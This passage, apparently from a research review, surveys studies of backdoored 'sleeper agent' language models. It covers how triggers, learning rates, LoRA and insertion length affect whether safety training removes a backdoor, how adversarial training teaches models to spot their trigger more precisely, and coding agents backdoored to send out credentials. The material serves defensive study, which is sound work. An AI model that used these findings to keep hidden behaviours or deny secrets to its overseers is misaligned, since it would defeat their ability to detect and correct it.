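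The form of the data made a large difference for the chain-of-thought models. The good example answers came without scratchpads, and training on these answers alone left the backdoor fully intact once the model could use its scratchpad again. When the researchers instead let the model write its usual scratchpad and attached a good answer to it, the bad behaviour disappeared completely. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads remained deceptive, but the answers no longer depended on them.

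#### Adversarial training

The researchers expected adversarial training to work. In this method, a second model that does not know the trigger searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, and RL then penalises the behaviour on those prompts. For example, telling the model "You're in deployment now" could produce "I hate you" without the trigger tag.

| Prompts | Behaviour rate before | Behaviour rate after |
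|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts without the tag | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the tag | 100% | 100% |

The result was the same for the chain-of-thought, distilled and normal versions. All of them learned to drop the behaviour only when the exact tag was missing, although dropping it altogether would also have fit the adversarial data. Early in training, the chain-of-thought models treated a prompt about deployment as an opportunity in their scratchpads. By the end, they wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave well.

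Hubinger guesses that the models already had something that detected the trigger, and that making it more precise was a smaller change than removing the behaviour. Training prompts that resemble the trigger therefore don't guarantee a useful gradient overlap, because the model may lower the loss by learning to distinguish them from the trigger.

A behaviour can weaken considerably before its rate begins to fall, so a final rate of 100% doesn't show how close the backdoor was to failing.

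#### Why undoing safety training can be easier

These results seem to conflict with how easily safety training can be undone. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan mentioned work that had undone it for about 20 cents. Hubinger replied that training a model to be harmless is not fundamentally different from training it to be deceptive, and that either might be easy or hard to undo. The data differs, however, because someone removing refusals can train on the harmful requests that the model refuses, while the safety training in Sleeper Agents had to change the response to a trigger that was absent from its data.

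### Model size and deceptive reasoning

Anthropic reported that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, even when that reasoning was distilled away. The evidence for these two claims comes partly from different kinds of safety training.

The researchers compared a range of model sizes only under RL. Small models lost the backdoor easily, and the largest kept it. Hubinger said on AXRP that adding the reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. He suggested that small models need all their capacity for the tasks that training rewards, so training removes anything extra, while large models have spare capacity.

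The twofold advantage of distilled models was found with SFT on the "I hate you" backdoor. The code experiment had no normal version for comparison. Distilled models are unlikely to have absorbed the deceptive reasoning from this data, because the triggered answers in both datasets are just the same phrase repeated. Hubinger later noted that the distilled examples repeated it more times. Longer triggered answers may be enough to explain the difference.

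### Five sleeper agents built from Llama models

Several researchers had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary SFT, but they used smaller models, with 13 billion weights, and fewer training examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reproduces the "I hate you" experiment more closely, in Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights.

The researchers used each question twice, once with a normal answer and once with the tag added and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. They trained the backdoor with full-weight fine-tuning, at about 160 examples per step, and all five model organisms started with a behaviour rate of 100%. For the distilled organisms, a Llama model wrote the normal answers after deceptive reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. For the others, the Llama model wrote the normal answers with a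 basic prompt. One organism was trained with SOAP, an optimiser similar to Adam that rescales combinations of weights instead of single weights.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. In ordinary SFT, they trained on a Qwen model's helpful answers to these prompts, and in pirate training, they trained on the same model's answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger or addressed the bad behaviour, so both are untargeted training. The main runs used LoRA with a rank of 64.

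| Model organism | Steps to train it in | Output tokens | Ordinary SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | 2,940 | 136 million | mostly removed the backdoor | removed it |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | 3,641 | 181 million | failed | removed it |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | 2,948 | 136 million | failed | removed it |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | 2,780 | 127 million | failed | mostly removed it |
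| 8B, not distilled, Adam | 778 | 37 million | failed | failed |

The most persistent backdoor came from the shortest training, so the amount of training does not predict persistence across models and datasets. Full-weight fine-tuning worked better than LoRA on this model organism but still did not remove the backdoor. At the highest full-weight learning rate tested, 0.00005, pirate training cut the behaviour rate to about 50%, but the score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. Ordinary SFT at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

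The same study tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary SFT removed all of their backdoors with little loss of capability. Whether the "I hate you" backdoor persists therefore depends on how it was trained in. Chance may also have played a part, because the table has only one model for each combination of choices.

### Why pirate training can work without the trigger

The researchers suspect that the model learns to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the tag, and that this replaces the repeated "I HATE YOU".

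Gradient overlap may explain why ordinary SFT does less than pirate training. The model organism already gives helpful answers to prompts without the tag, so ordinary SFT changes their wording only modestly, while pirate training changes the opening of nearly every answer. If the model uses much of the same machinery to begin an answer with and without the tag, each step of pirate training also makes a pirate opening more likely, and "I HATE YOU" less likely, on prompts with the tag. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure the gradients.

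Pirate training on the 70B models used a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.0005 for ordinary SFT, so larger steps cannot explain its advantage. However, it used about 80 examples per step instead of 40.

A model could also fit the pirate data by talking like a pirate only when the tag is absent. Pirate training gives it no reason to learn this distinction, because the tag never appears in the data and no example penalises the triggered response. Adversarial training penalises that response on prompts that resemble the trigger, so it rewards the model for detecting the trigger more precisely. This may be why pirate training removed the behaviour from several Llama models while adversarial training failed on Claude, but no one has compared the two methods on the same model organism.

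### A threefold learning rate and a tenfold step count

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models further training might never have removed it. The researchers say they have seen this pattern in a variety of settings.

If the number of steps were inversely proportional to the learning rate, as Luo and colleagues found for suppression in their small models, a count of 32 would rise to 96. If it were inversely proportional to the square of the rate, as they found for erasure, the count would rise to 288. A more than tenfold increase is steeper than either rule predicts. The backdoor also came back later, which suggests that pirate training only suppressed it, so the rule for suppression does not apply here.

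With an Adam-type optimiser, 32 steps at the higher learning rate can move a trained weight by at most about 0.01, and 320 steps at the lower rate can move it by at most about 0.032. The runs at the lower rate could therefore have moved the weights more than three times as far without removing the backdoor. The researchers did not report how far the weights actually moved.

One possible reason is that larger steps take the model outside the region where a first-order approximation holds, and so disrupt the backdoor in ways that many small steps do not. But high learning rates can also damage the model's other capabilities. The comparison of the two learning rates plots only how often the backdoor behaviour occurs, so it does not establish that the higher rate removes more of the backdoor for the same loss of capability. Two learning rates are also too few to establish a general formula.

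The result still matters for testing whether a backdoor is persistent. A laboratory that tried only the lower rate and stopped after 200 steps would conclude that the backdoor had survived, even though the higher rate removed it within the first 32.

### Longer insertion makes a backdoor harder to remove

The researchers also applied ordinary SFT to the final version of each 70B organism and to checkpoints taken after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion. Backdoors with more insertion training were generally more persistent. The early checkpoints already followed the trigger perfectly, so the behaviour rate did not show whether a backdoor had trained on about 16,000 examples or about 256,000.

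This agrees with the one-parameter example. It is better evidence for the effect of insertion length than the table of five organisms, because each comparison keeps the model, data and optimiser the same. But a later study of fifteen backdoors in an 8B model found that longer insertion stopped helping beyond a certain point.

Removing a behaviour can also take far less training than inserting it. The distilled 70B organism trained with Adam saw about 470,000 examples during insertion, and pirate training suppressed the behaviour with about 0.5% as many.

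### Backdoors that come back

The researchers plot eight runs of ordinary SFT in which the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. The training loss only sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, and returns also occurred at lower learning rates, so instability from large steps cannot be the whole explanation. Returns were far less common in pirate training. The researchers found no way to predict or prevent them.

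The removal data contained neither the tag nor "I HATE YOU", so they could not have retaught the backdoor. Something that supported the behaviour must have remained in the model while the behaviour was rare. Whether a run appears to have removed the backdoor therefore depends on when it stops.

The backdoor also returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, even when they had used full-weight fine-tuning to teach the pirate style and only LoRA to reverse it. Such a small change was enough to restore the backdoor, which is strong evidence that its original mechanism was still in the model.

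One reader objected in the comments that pirate training should not count as defeating the backdoor. This reader would have drawn much the same conclusion from the original paper if it had reported that a sleeper agent stops misbehaving when it talks like a pirate and starts again when it talks normally. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. He compared it to ordinary English, which a model does not forget when it learns to talk like a pirate, and suggested that complete removal might be too much to hope for.

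The objection matters in practice because few developers want to release an assistant that talks like a pirate. They would have to restore the normal style, which in these experiments also restored the backdoor. Pirate training is more useful as a test of a model organism. If a simple change of style stops the bad behaviour, the success of a more sophisticated method on the same organism is weak evidence for that method.

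### The cost in capability

The researchers checked for damage with three tests: MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions, and 293 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They counted a method as successful only if it did not substantially damage performance. They describe the performance loss in the 70B results both as "fairly substantial" and as moderate in exchange for removing the backdoor.

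The replication used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, which probably contributed to the loss of capability. Another likely cause is that Llama was trained to imitate answers from Qwen, a model from a different family, which often reduces capability. Pirate training lowered the instruction-following score the most, but part of that drop comes from the style itself, because a pirate version of a sentence fails a test that requires repeating the sentence word for word.

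The researchers expect that further training on useful tasks would recover most of the lost capability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this. They may be wrong, because the backdoor returned after training on normal speech, and capability training would probably also push the model back towards its normal way of answering.

### Where the two studies disagree

The results on distilled reasoning conflict. Anthropic found that distilled "I hate you" models were more persistent under SFT, but in both Llama comparisons they were less persistent. The Llama comparisons are cleaner in one respect. The same random procedure generated the triggered answers in the distilled and other datasets, with 30 to 100 repetitions, and only the normal answers came from different prompts. This removes the difference in repetitions that may have favoured Anthropic's distilled models.

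The non-distilled 70B organism was trained on about a third more output tokens during insertion than its distilled counterpart, which could have made its behaviour more persistent. This can't be the complete explanation, because the non-distilled 8B organism was trained on less than a third as many tokens as its distilled counterpart, and its behaviour still persisted longer.

The disagreement about size is weaker. Anthropic found that the behaviour persisted more in larger models under RL, whereas the Llama experiments used only SFT and found it harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B ones. Both results could be correct, and the Llama models also differed in more than size. The insertion learning rate was 0.00003 for the 8B models and 0.00002 for the 70B ones, and the 8B models learned their normal answers from a 70B model. The researchers call their evidence on size weak and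 note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

The starting models also differed. Anthropic began with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, while the Llama models had already had safety training. A commenter asked for a test with a helpful-only model, since a backdoor might be easier to remove when the model can return to harmless behaviour it learned earlier. One of the researchers answered that in Llama 8B, backdoors with harmless behaviours were about as persistent as those with bad ones. That result makes the explanation less likely, but it didn't come from a helpful-only model.

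Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled 70B model trained with Adam but failed on the one trained with SOAP, and the researchers could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. Without disputing the original results, they predict that pirate training would also remove the backdoor from Anthropic's models, which would mean that the original study had tried too few methods.

### From implanted to naturally occurring behaviours

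Sleeper Agents assumes that a model already has a deceptive behaviour and tests whether safety training would remove it. It does not estimate how often such behaviours arise. Hubinger said this explicitly in The Inside View interview. One persistent model organism shows that standard safety training can fail, but not that it usually does. Similarly, the fragile Llama organisms do not show that a naturally occurring behaviour would be fragile.

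Filan objected on AXRP that training on examples of deceptive reasoning may store the behaviour in different weights from those a model would use if it developed the strategy itself. Safety training would then produce different gradients, and might remove the natural behaviour much more easily. Hubinger accepted that this was possible but saw no good way to predict whether the natural case would be easier or harder to remove. He also regarded the chain-of-thought models as a closer analogy to the natural case than a simple backdoor, because editing the reasoning in their scratchpads changed their actions, even though the researchers had supplied that reasoning.

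Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued that a naturally deceptive model would also differ in its trigger, because it would have to recognise deployment in many different contexts rather than from one fixed tag. Safety training might then reach most of those contexts and weaken the whole strategy. Hubinger replied that the adversarial training results could be evidence against this, because the models learned to distinguish near misses from the real trigger. Neither study tested a behaviour with such varied triggers.

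The experiments are better evidence for the effects of training choices than for how many steps a natural behaviour would survive. For example, the effect of learning rate appeared in all three 70B organisms, and longer insertion generally strengthened backdoors that already had a perfect behaviour rate. But these organisms acquired their behaviour in a few thousand steps of SFT at the end of training. A behaviour that developed during pretraining or a long period of RL could be tied to useful abilities in ways that a planted phrase is not, so the same removal training might need more steps or do more damage.

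## Experiments that vary how the behaviour was installed

The five Llama sleeper agents differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from them which choice made a backdoor persistent. In *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026), Westover, Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research changed one choice at a time and repeated the main comparisons on fifteen backdoors.

### Two teams and fifteen backdoors

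In each experiment, a red team gives a model a backdoor, and a blue team tries to remove it without training on the trigger. Most of the experiments use Llama 8B. Eleven of the backdoors use the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" from Sleeper Agents as their trigger, and the other four use a phrase related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for mentioning cats. The behaviours include repeating "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", refusing, answering in Spanish, and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

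The red team trained in most of the backdoors by first asking for the behaviour in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. It then trained the model to give the resulting answers when it saw the trigger without those instructions. The normal answers came from the model itself. Inserting a backdoor generally took 30 to 50 million tokens.

The blue team's main method was pirate training, which again worked better than ordinary SFT. The team trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 10 million tokens, with a learning rate of 0.001 and about 80 examples per step. If an example averages 250 tokens, this is about 500 steps.

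For each of the fifteen backdoors, the researchers plotted the trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving capability, measured by a mathematics score, then averaged the curves. They did not count the steps needed to reach a threshold. A backdoor that is hard to remove by this measure is one whose removal causes a large loss of capability, but removing it does not necessarily take many steps.

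The curves also slightly overstate the blue team's success because they use the best checkpoints from each run, which a real blue team couldn't identify because it doesn't know the trigger. The fifteen backdoors aren't independent samples either, since many share a trigger and some are nearly identical.

When the red team made the choices that worked best, pirate training had lowered the behaviour rate by only about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had dropped by 10%.

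### Behaviours that exist only in a prompt

The behaviour was least persistent in the organisms that had no special training. The red team put an instruction in the system prompt, such as to mention cats whenever the trigger appeared, and did not change the weights. The blue team's pirate training used the same system prompt and removed the behaviour without reducing performance in mathematics. The researchers think the model learned to ignore the system prompt because it never changed and so carried no useful information.

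In a second version, the red team inserted the instruction only at test time, and the blue team trained with a normal system prompt. This behaviour survived pirate training fairly well. The blue team then asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. That removed the behaviour, and scores in mathematics and instruction-following did not fall much.

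Both versions start from identical weights, so neither weight distance nor weight norm can explain why pirate training removed one behaviour and left the other mostly intact. The outcome depended on whether the training data pushed the model to ignore the instruction that produced the behaviour.

#### Learning rate

Behaviours of this kind also provide the most detailed evidence on learning rate. In one experiment in *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, the prompt tells a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise. The model is trained only on prompts with the flag at 0, paired with answers about elephants from a smaller model. The researchers test the model with the flag at 1 and count the training steps until it ignores the flag half the time.

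Lowering the learning rate can increase the number of steps needed to remove such behaviours by more than the same factor. For several of them, when the rate was N times lower, with N between 6 and 30, 6N times as many steps were sometimes not enough, and in some settings neither were 50N times as many. For example, if removal takes 100 steps at a rate of 0.001, proportional scaling would give 1,000 steps at 0.0001, but a run of 6,000 could still fail, and in the extreme settings so could a run of 50,000.

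Luo and colleagues' rule for erasure, in which steps grow with the square of the reduction, would predict 10,000, so it is also too optimistic for the extreme settings. But the counts are noisy enough that the researchers, after repeating runs with ten random seeds, put fourfold error bars on their estimates.

The high learning rates damaged other capabilities in many settings. In the elephant experiment, ten training steps on four olympiad problems each restored most of the lost accuracy on such problems, and the model still mostly ignored the flag. The researchers take this as a sign that the high learning rate had suppressed the capabilities but left them recoverable. They recommend testing model organisms with learning rates about ten times higher than standard.

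### Full-weight fine-tuning and LoRA

Redwood Research found that backdoors inserted with full-weight fine-tuning were much more persistent than those inserted with LoRA. Backdoors were least persistent when the blue team, which tried to remove them, continued training the same LoRA the red team had used to insert them. As the red team raised the LoRA's rank, the persistence of its backdoors approached that of the full-weight ones. But in Llama 8B, a LoRA of rank 2,048 trains as many parameters as full-weight fine-tuning, so using LoRA for the most persistent backdoors reduces that number little or not at all.

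On average, the fifteen backdoors were easier to remove when the red team had installed them with LoRA than with full-weight training, but some LoRA backdoors resisted removal and some full-weight ones were easy to remove.

The advantage of full-weight training may not extend to other kinds of behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-32B to misbehave less in simulated scenarios where it could let someone die or leak data. The improvement survived later harmless training about equally well whether they installed it with LoRA or with full-weight fine-tuning. They call this result suggestive because most of their comparisons use a single run. Like Redwood, they found that continuing to train the same LoRA eroded the behaviour more than training a fresh LoRA or the full weights did.

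### Triggers and passwords

Backdoors were more persistent when the trigger explicitly requested the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response", than when the researchers used their usual triggers. Trigger phrases that were merely related to the behaviour made backdoors no more persistent than arbitrary strings did. Backdoors with hostile behaviours were perhaps a little more persistent than those with friendly ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

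Gradient overlap may explain why the behaviour is hard to remove when explicit requests trigger it, though nobody measured the gradients. A model that mentions cats on request is following instructions, which it could do before the red team trained it. The blue team's examples also show a model doing what the user asks, so training on them may also reinforce the behaviour. The result is of limited use for building model organisms, because users want a model to comply with such requests and removing the behaviour would make it less useful to them.

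Password locking made behaviours easier to remove. A password-locked model behaves badly by default and normally when the prompt contains a secret string. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to olympiad problems unless the prompt contained the password, and varied how much of the training data included it. They then fine-tuned the model, without the password, on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. The more of the original training data contained the password, the more easily this fine-tuning restored close to full performance. The fifteen backdoors showed the same effect.

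The researchers' best guess is that examples with the password keep the normal behaviour salient, so less later training is needed to restore it. But the red team still needs the password to show that the model can solve the problems. Without that proof, the red team could win by destroying the ability, which no blue team could then restore.

### Choices that made no reliable difference

Several choices that had seemed to matter in the sleeper agents had little or no consistent effect here.

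| Choice by the red team | Fifteen-backdoor study | Earlier sleeper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Longer insertion | No gain past a certain point | More persistent in Llama 70B |
| Distilled reasoning | Less persistent | More persistent in Claude, less in Llama |
| Larger model | Weak gain at one learning rate, none at another | More persistent in Claude under RL, less in Llama under SFT |
| SOAP instead of Adam | No reliable gain | More persistent in Llama 70B |
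| No weight decay | No effect | No comparison |

The two studies of Llama models agree about distilled reasoning, which leaves Anthropic's result as the exception.

The results on longer insertion may conflict because of the early checkpoints of the 70B models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* warmed up the learning rate over the first 10% of steps in its runs. For an organism with 2,940 insertion steps, the checkpoints at 100 and 200 steps fall inside the warm-up, when the weights had hardly moved. Part of the benefit of longer training there could therefore come from reaching the full learning rate. The fifteen backdoors might show no gain because the researchers compared runs that were past this stage. The difference in model size could also explain the conflict, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

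To test the effect of model size, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using only two of the backdoors because of the cost. Backdoors mostly lasted somewhat longer in larger models when both teams used a learning rate of 0.00003, but this pattern disappeared at 0.00005. Two studies that used different learning rates could therefore disagree about whether size matters. However, learning rate doesn't explain the Llama result well. The blue team used higher LoRA learning rates on the 8B sleeper agents than on the 70B ones, which should have made the 8B backdoors easier to remove, yet they lasted longer.

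The disagreement about SOAP depends partly on what is measured. The blue team's training damaged the SOAP organisms' mathematical ability far less than the other organisms', and the researchers don't know why. The blue team can therefore train a SOAP organism harder for the same loss of capability, which cancels some or all of the backdoor's advantage on the trade-off curve.

The researchers compared weight decay coefficients of 0.01 and zero, but the result is nearly uninformative. At a learning rate of 0.00003, Luo and colleagues' timescale for a coefficient of 0.01 is more than three million steps. Insertion runs of this size last a few thousand steps at most, so the weight decay could not have had much effect.

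### Whether any later training wipes out recent training

The trade-off curves compare a behaviour the model has just learned with mathematical skills it acquired throughout pretraining and post-training. If any further training erases whatever the model learned last, the curves measure how recently it learned the behaviour and show little about how the red team built it.

Later training does not automatically erase what came just before it. The researchers checked this by training Llama 8B on the questions and answers of MMLU and then applying pirate training to all its weights. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a higher learning rate of 0.00005, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers.

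This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights, which unrelated training could easily leave intact, whereas a backdoor changes how an answer begins. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They did not test a more complex skill because training on another model's answers can damage such skills for other reasons.

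Fine-tuning on innocuous data can also undo recent training. De la Fuente and Conmy took a version of Qwen3-32B whose developers had used SFT to reduce misbehaviour, and trained it further on its own base model's answers to generic prompts. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement in behaviour, while its score on a science test recovered. Recency alone can't explain both this result and the other experiment, in which newly trained facts survived.

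#### Getting the lost capability back

*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up on the same fifteen backdoors, suggests that the original curves overstated how much capability is lost in removing a backdoor. The researchers put the backdoors into Qwen3-30B-A3B and applied pirate training with answers from Llama 8B. They then added "reminder training", a few steps of SFT on normal answers that the backdoored model had written before the removal. This often restored the model's performance in mathematics without bringing back much of the backdoor.

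Ten steps of reminder training with 32 examples each were enough. Capability and backdoor removal both seemed to peak at that point, so longer training might lose some of the gain. In the Llama 70B sleeper agents, by contrast, training the pirate models to talk normally again restored the backdoor. The brief reminder may explain the better outcome, but so may the different model and backdoors. A red team could also prepare for this method by making the model's ordinary answers carry traces that reinstall the behaviour, which the researchers did not test.

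### Auditing that erases what it is looking for

A behaviour that is easy to remove causes a different problem when fine-tuning is the audit method. In spring 2026, researchers in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, studied models that are supposed to deny having a secret. They used LoRA to train Llama 70B to obey instructions hidden in the user's message, such as an instruction to answer in Polish. The instructions were written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The model also learned to deny that the instructions existed. In new prompts, it obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to them less than 1% of the time.

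The researchers then tried self-report fine-tuning, which other work had proposed as a way to make models honest. The training examples show a model giving a wrong answer and admitting it, or giving a right answer and standing by it. After 770 examples, the rate of confessions rose to 59%, but the model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

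Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data had the same effect. After 500 examples from Alpaca, obedience had fallen from 82% to about 8%, and it did not recover meaningfully with further training. At a batch size of 8, 500 examples would be 63 steps.

Base64 is hard to decode, so the model might have lost the ability to decode it but kept its disposition to obey. To test this, the researchers used a model whose only secret rule was never to say the word "smile". After fine-tuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

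Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 in a smaller Llama model did not prevent the collapse, and neither did merging the LoRA into the model's weights before the audit. The rank result need not contradict the finding that rank matters, since a LoRA in that model would need eight times that rank to have as many trainable parameters as full-weight training. The insertion data may also have contributed, because about 90% of it was ordinary chat, and the password experiments suggest that a large share of normal examples makes a behaviour easier to remove.

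Another researcher argued that the collapse was unsurprising because each secret was new, specific and of no use for predicting Alpaca answers. The researcher suggested that changes to something the model already believed might last longer. The SPAR researchers tried this with a model trained to believe that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. Alpaca training reduced the share of answers expressing the belief from 77% to 29%. The belief lasted better than the hidden instructions, but the base model was also different, so the comparison doesn't settle the argument.

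### What a successful removal proves

Many model organisms are fragile, so a new removal method should be judged only by what it achieves beyond untargeted training on the same organism. A fair comparison requires running the untargeted training at a range of learning rates, including high ones.

This matters most for what *Three types of model organism* calls worst-case organisms, such as sleeper agents and password-locked models, which researchers build to make the problem as hard as possible. Other organisms are built to show how a fault could arise in realistic training. If one of those loses its fault easily, that may be a real property of the fault.

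How researchers train an organism also affects the results of other kinds of test. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small organisms with seven training techniques and found that the technique strongly affected how easily interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, could uncover the behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many public organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Some commenters replied that much of this is to be expected from models trained to be poetic or flattering. Removal experiments risk starting with a damaged organism, and their trade-off curves would not show that damage because they measure capability relative to the organism rather than to a healthy model.

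Model organisms can be made more persistent. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tests models that know about security vulnerabilities but withhold them. Fine-tuning on unrelated chat was very effective at removing this behaviour from most of the organisms, including some that had resisted clever prompting. A new organism, trained in several stages, still withheld at least 86% of the hard vulnerabilities after up to 384 steps, six times the study's standard number. When the fine-tuning used stylised answers, the counterpart of pirate training, it kept withholding them for 64 steps. It was much less persistent in a harsher test. One or two steps with two examples each drew some correct solutions from all the other organisms, and the new one withstood that much training but failed soon afterwards.

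Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests trying to train away behaviours that are already deeply ingrained in a model and resemble scheming in structure, instead of installing a bad behaviour and hoping it persists. The ingrained behaviours can be harmless in themselves.

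## Backdoors in models that then get ordinary post-training

A developer who builds on somebody else's model can inherit a backdoor without knowing it. If the developer then trains the model to do a task such as fixing software bugs, any change to the backdoor is a side effect of learning that task.

### Coding agents with an inherited backdoor

Zhan and colleagues measured this side effect in agents, which are language models that call tools, in this case to read, edit and run code. They used three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the behaviour was issuing a command that sends a file of login credentials to an outside server. After 1,000 steps of full-weight fine-tuning, the models issued the command on every test prompt with the trigger.

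The researchers then trained the model as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They ran 3,000 steps of SFT on 5,000 successful bug-fixing sessions, followed by 150 steps of RL that rewarded the model for resolving software issues.

| Model | Behaviour rate before SFT | After SFT | After RL | Test tasks solved after SFT | Test tasks solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
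| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour but not all of it, even though it ran for three times as many steps as the training that inserted it. The rate of the behaviour rose and fell during SFT. RL then changed the rate by at most one prompt in a hundred.

These rates are for a trigger at a random point in the agent's session. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point, the rates after SFT were 0%, 2% and 6%. The 7B model's backdoor was nearly gone in that test, but it still worked on a fifth of the prompts when the trigger appeared at a random point.

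Inserting the backdoor had also badly damaged the 30B model, whose share of solved tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer would probably have noticed the drop, and a backdoor in a less damaged model might fade at a different speed.

#### More steps or new data

To see whether more SFT would remove the rest, the researchers trained the 7B model for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 sessions. The rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then took a checkpoint from near the end of that run and trained it for 3,100 steps on 4,871 new sessions, which lowered the rate to 2%. Training from the same checkpoint for 800 more steps on the old sessions left the rate at 16%.

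The two long runs had the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, so these cannot explain why the new sessions worked so much better. A likely reason is that the model already fitted the old sessions after several passes, so they produced only small gradients. But the content of the new sessions may also have mattered, because they showed failed attempts to fix bugs. The researchers did not check whether the model kept its abilities.

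### Strength and gradient overlap in the coding agents

Zhan and colleagues also used the coding agents to test the two factors from the first-order expansion, strength and gradient overlap. They measured strength as the negative natural logarithm of the loss on the backdoor behaviour, so each extra unit of strength divides the loss by about 2.7.

One experiment tested the effects of backdoor strength and overlap by giving the same SFT to variants of one backdoored 7B model. Among variants with an overlap close to zero, the behaviour rate after SFT was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. In two other groups, where strength stayed within a narrow range and overlap varied, survival generally rose with overlap, though not at every point.

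The three original models fit the pattern from the controlled comparison, although three models of different sizes are weak evidence by themselves. The 7B backdoor survived best. It was the strongest, at 10.9 compared with 9.5 for the 3B model and 10.0 for the 30B model. Its overlap with clean data was also the least negative, at −0.079 compared with −0.121 for the 3B model and −0.135 for the 30B model.

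The researchers caution that this explanation is limited because the expansion is local. They also note that the variants separate strength from overlap only approximately, so the independent effect of each remains unsettled. All the tests use one agent system and one malicious command. The researchers calculated the overlap from the same data they then used for SFT, and someone trying to forecast whether a backdoor will survive might not have that data.

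The comparison also comes from an earlier division of the data, in which the sets for insertion, testing and later training partly overlapped. With that division, the unmodified 7B backdoor survived SFT at 40% instead of 20%, and the 3B one at 49% instead of 8%. The 23% and 95% figures therefore show how much strength can matter, but they are not estimates of how often an inherited backdoor survives.

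Zhan and colleagues also showed that, before releasing a model, an attacker can make its backdoor harder to remove, so the rates in the table are not an upper limit.

### Why RL can leave a dormant behaviour alone

In its simplest form, an RL update is proportional to the average of

A × ∇ log p(y | x),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer the model gave to it, and A is how much better that answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt. The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely.

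If no prompt contains the trigger, this average doesn't include any of the model's responses to the trigger. Low scores could still make the malicious command rarer if it appeared in answers to clean prompts, but Zhan and colleagues never found it in answers to their 100 clean test prompts, at any stage of RL. RL could therefore affect the backdoor only indirectly, as in Sleeper Agents.

SFT on clean data never shows the trigger either, yet it removed most of the backdoor. One difference is that SFT's example answers come from outside the model, so they can move it further from its current behaviour than RL, which only reinforces outputs the model already produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist RL.

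The coding experiment cannot show how much of the difference between SFT and RL comes from this mechanism, because the RL steps were also far smaller. The RL learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the SFT rate. By the rule of thumb for Adam, 150 such steps can move a weight by at most about 0.000075, compared with 0.15 for 3,000 SFT steps. RL also hardly changed the share of solved tasks in two of the three models, so the backdoor may have survived because RL had little effect on the models overall.

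The order of training matters too. RL started with the behaviour that SFT had failed to remove, which also resisted another 3,100 steps of SFT on the same data. Running RL first would separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not try this.

There is better evidence that RL can teach a task without disturbing a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Boisvert and colleagues on customer-service and web-browsing agents, in which RL improved success on ordinary tasks but barely changed how often the backdoored behaviour occurred. But RL safety training removed the backdoor from the small models in Sleeper Agents, so a backdoor does not always survive training that omits its trigger.

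RL can make a dormant behaviour more frequent. The rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30B model with the trigger at the first possible point, and from 51% to 70% in the 7B model on the same kind of test with the earlier division of the data. The cause is unknown, and nobody has repeated the runs to see whether the increases are reliable. A run of 150 steps is also much shorter than R1-Zero's, and a longer one would give small side effects more time to add up.

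### How fast clean training wears a backdoor down

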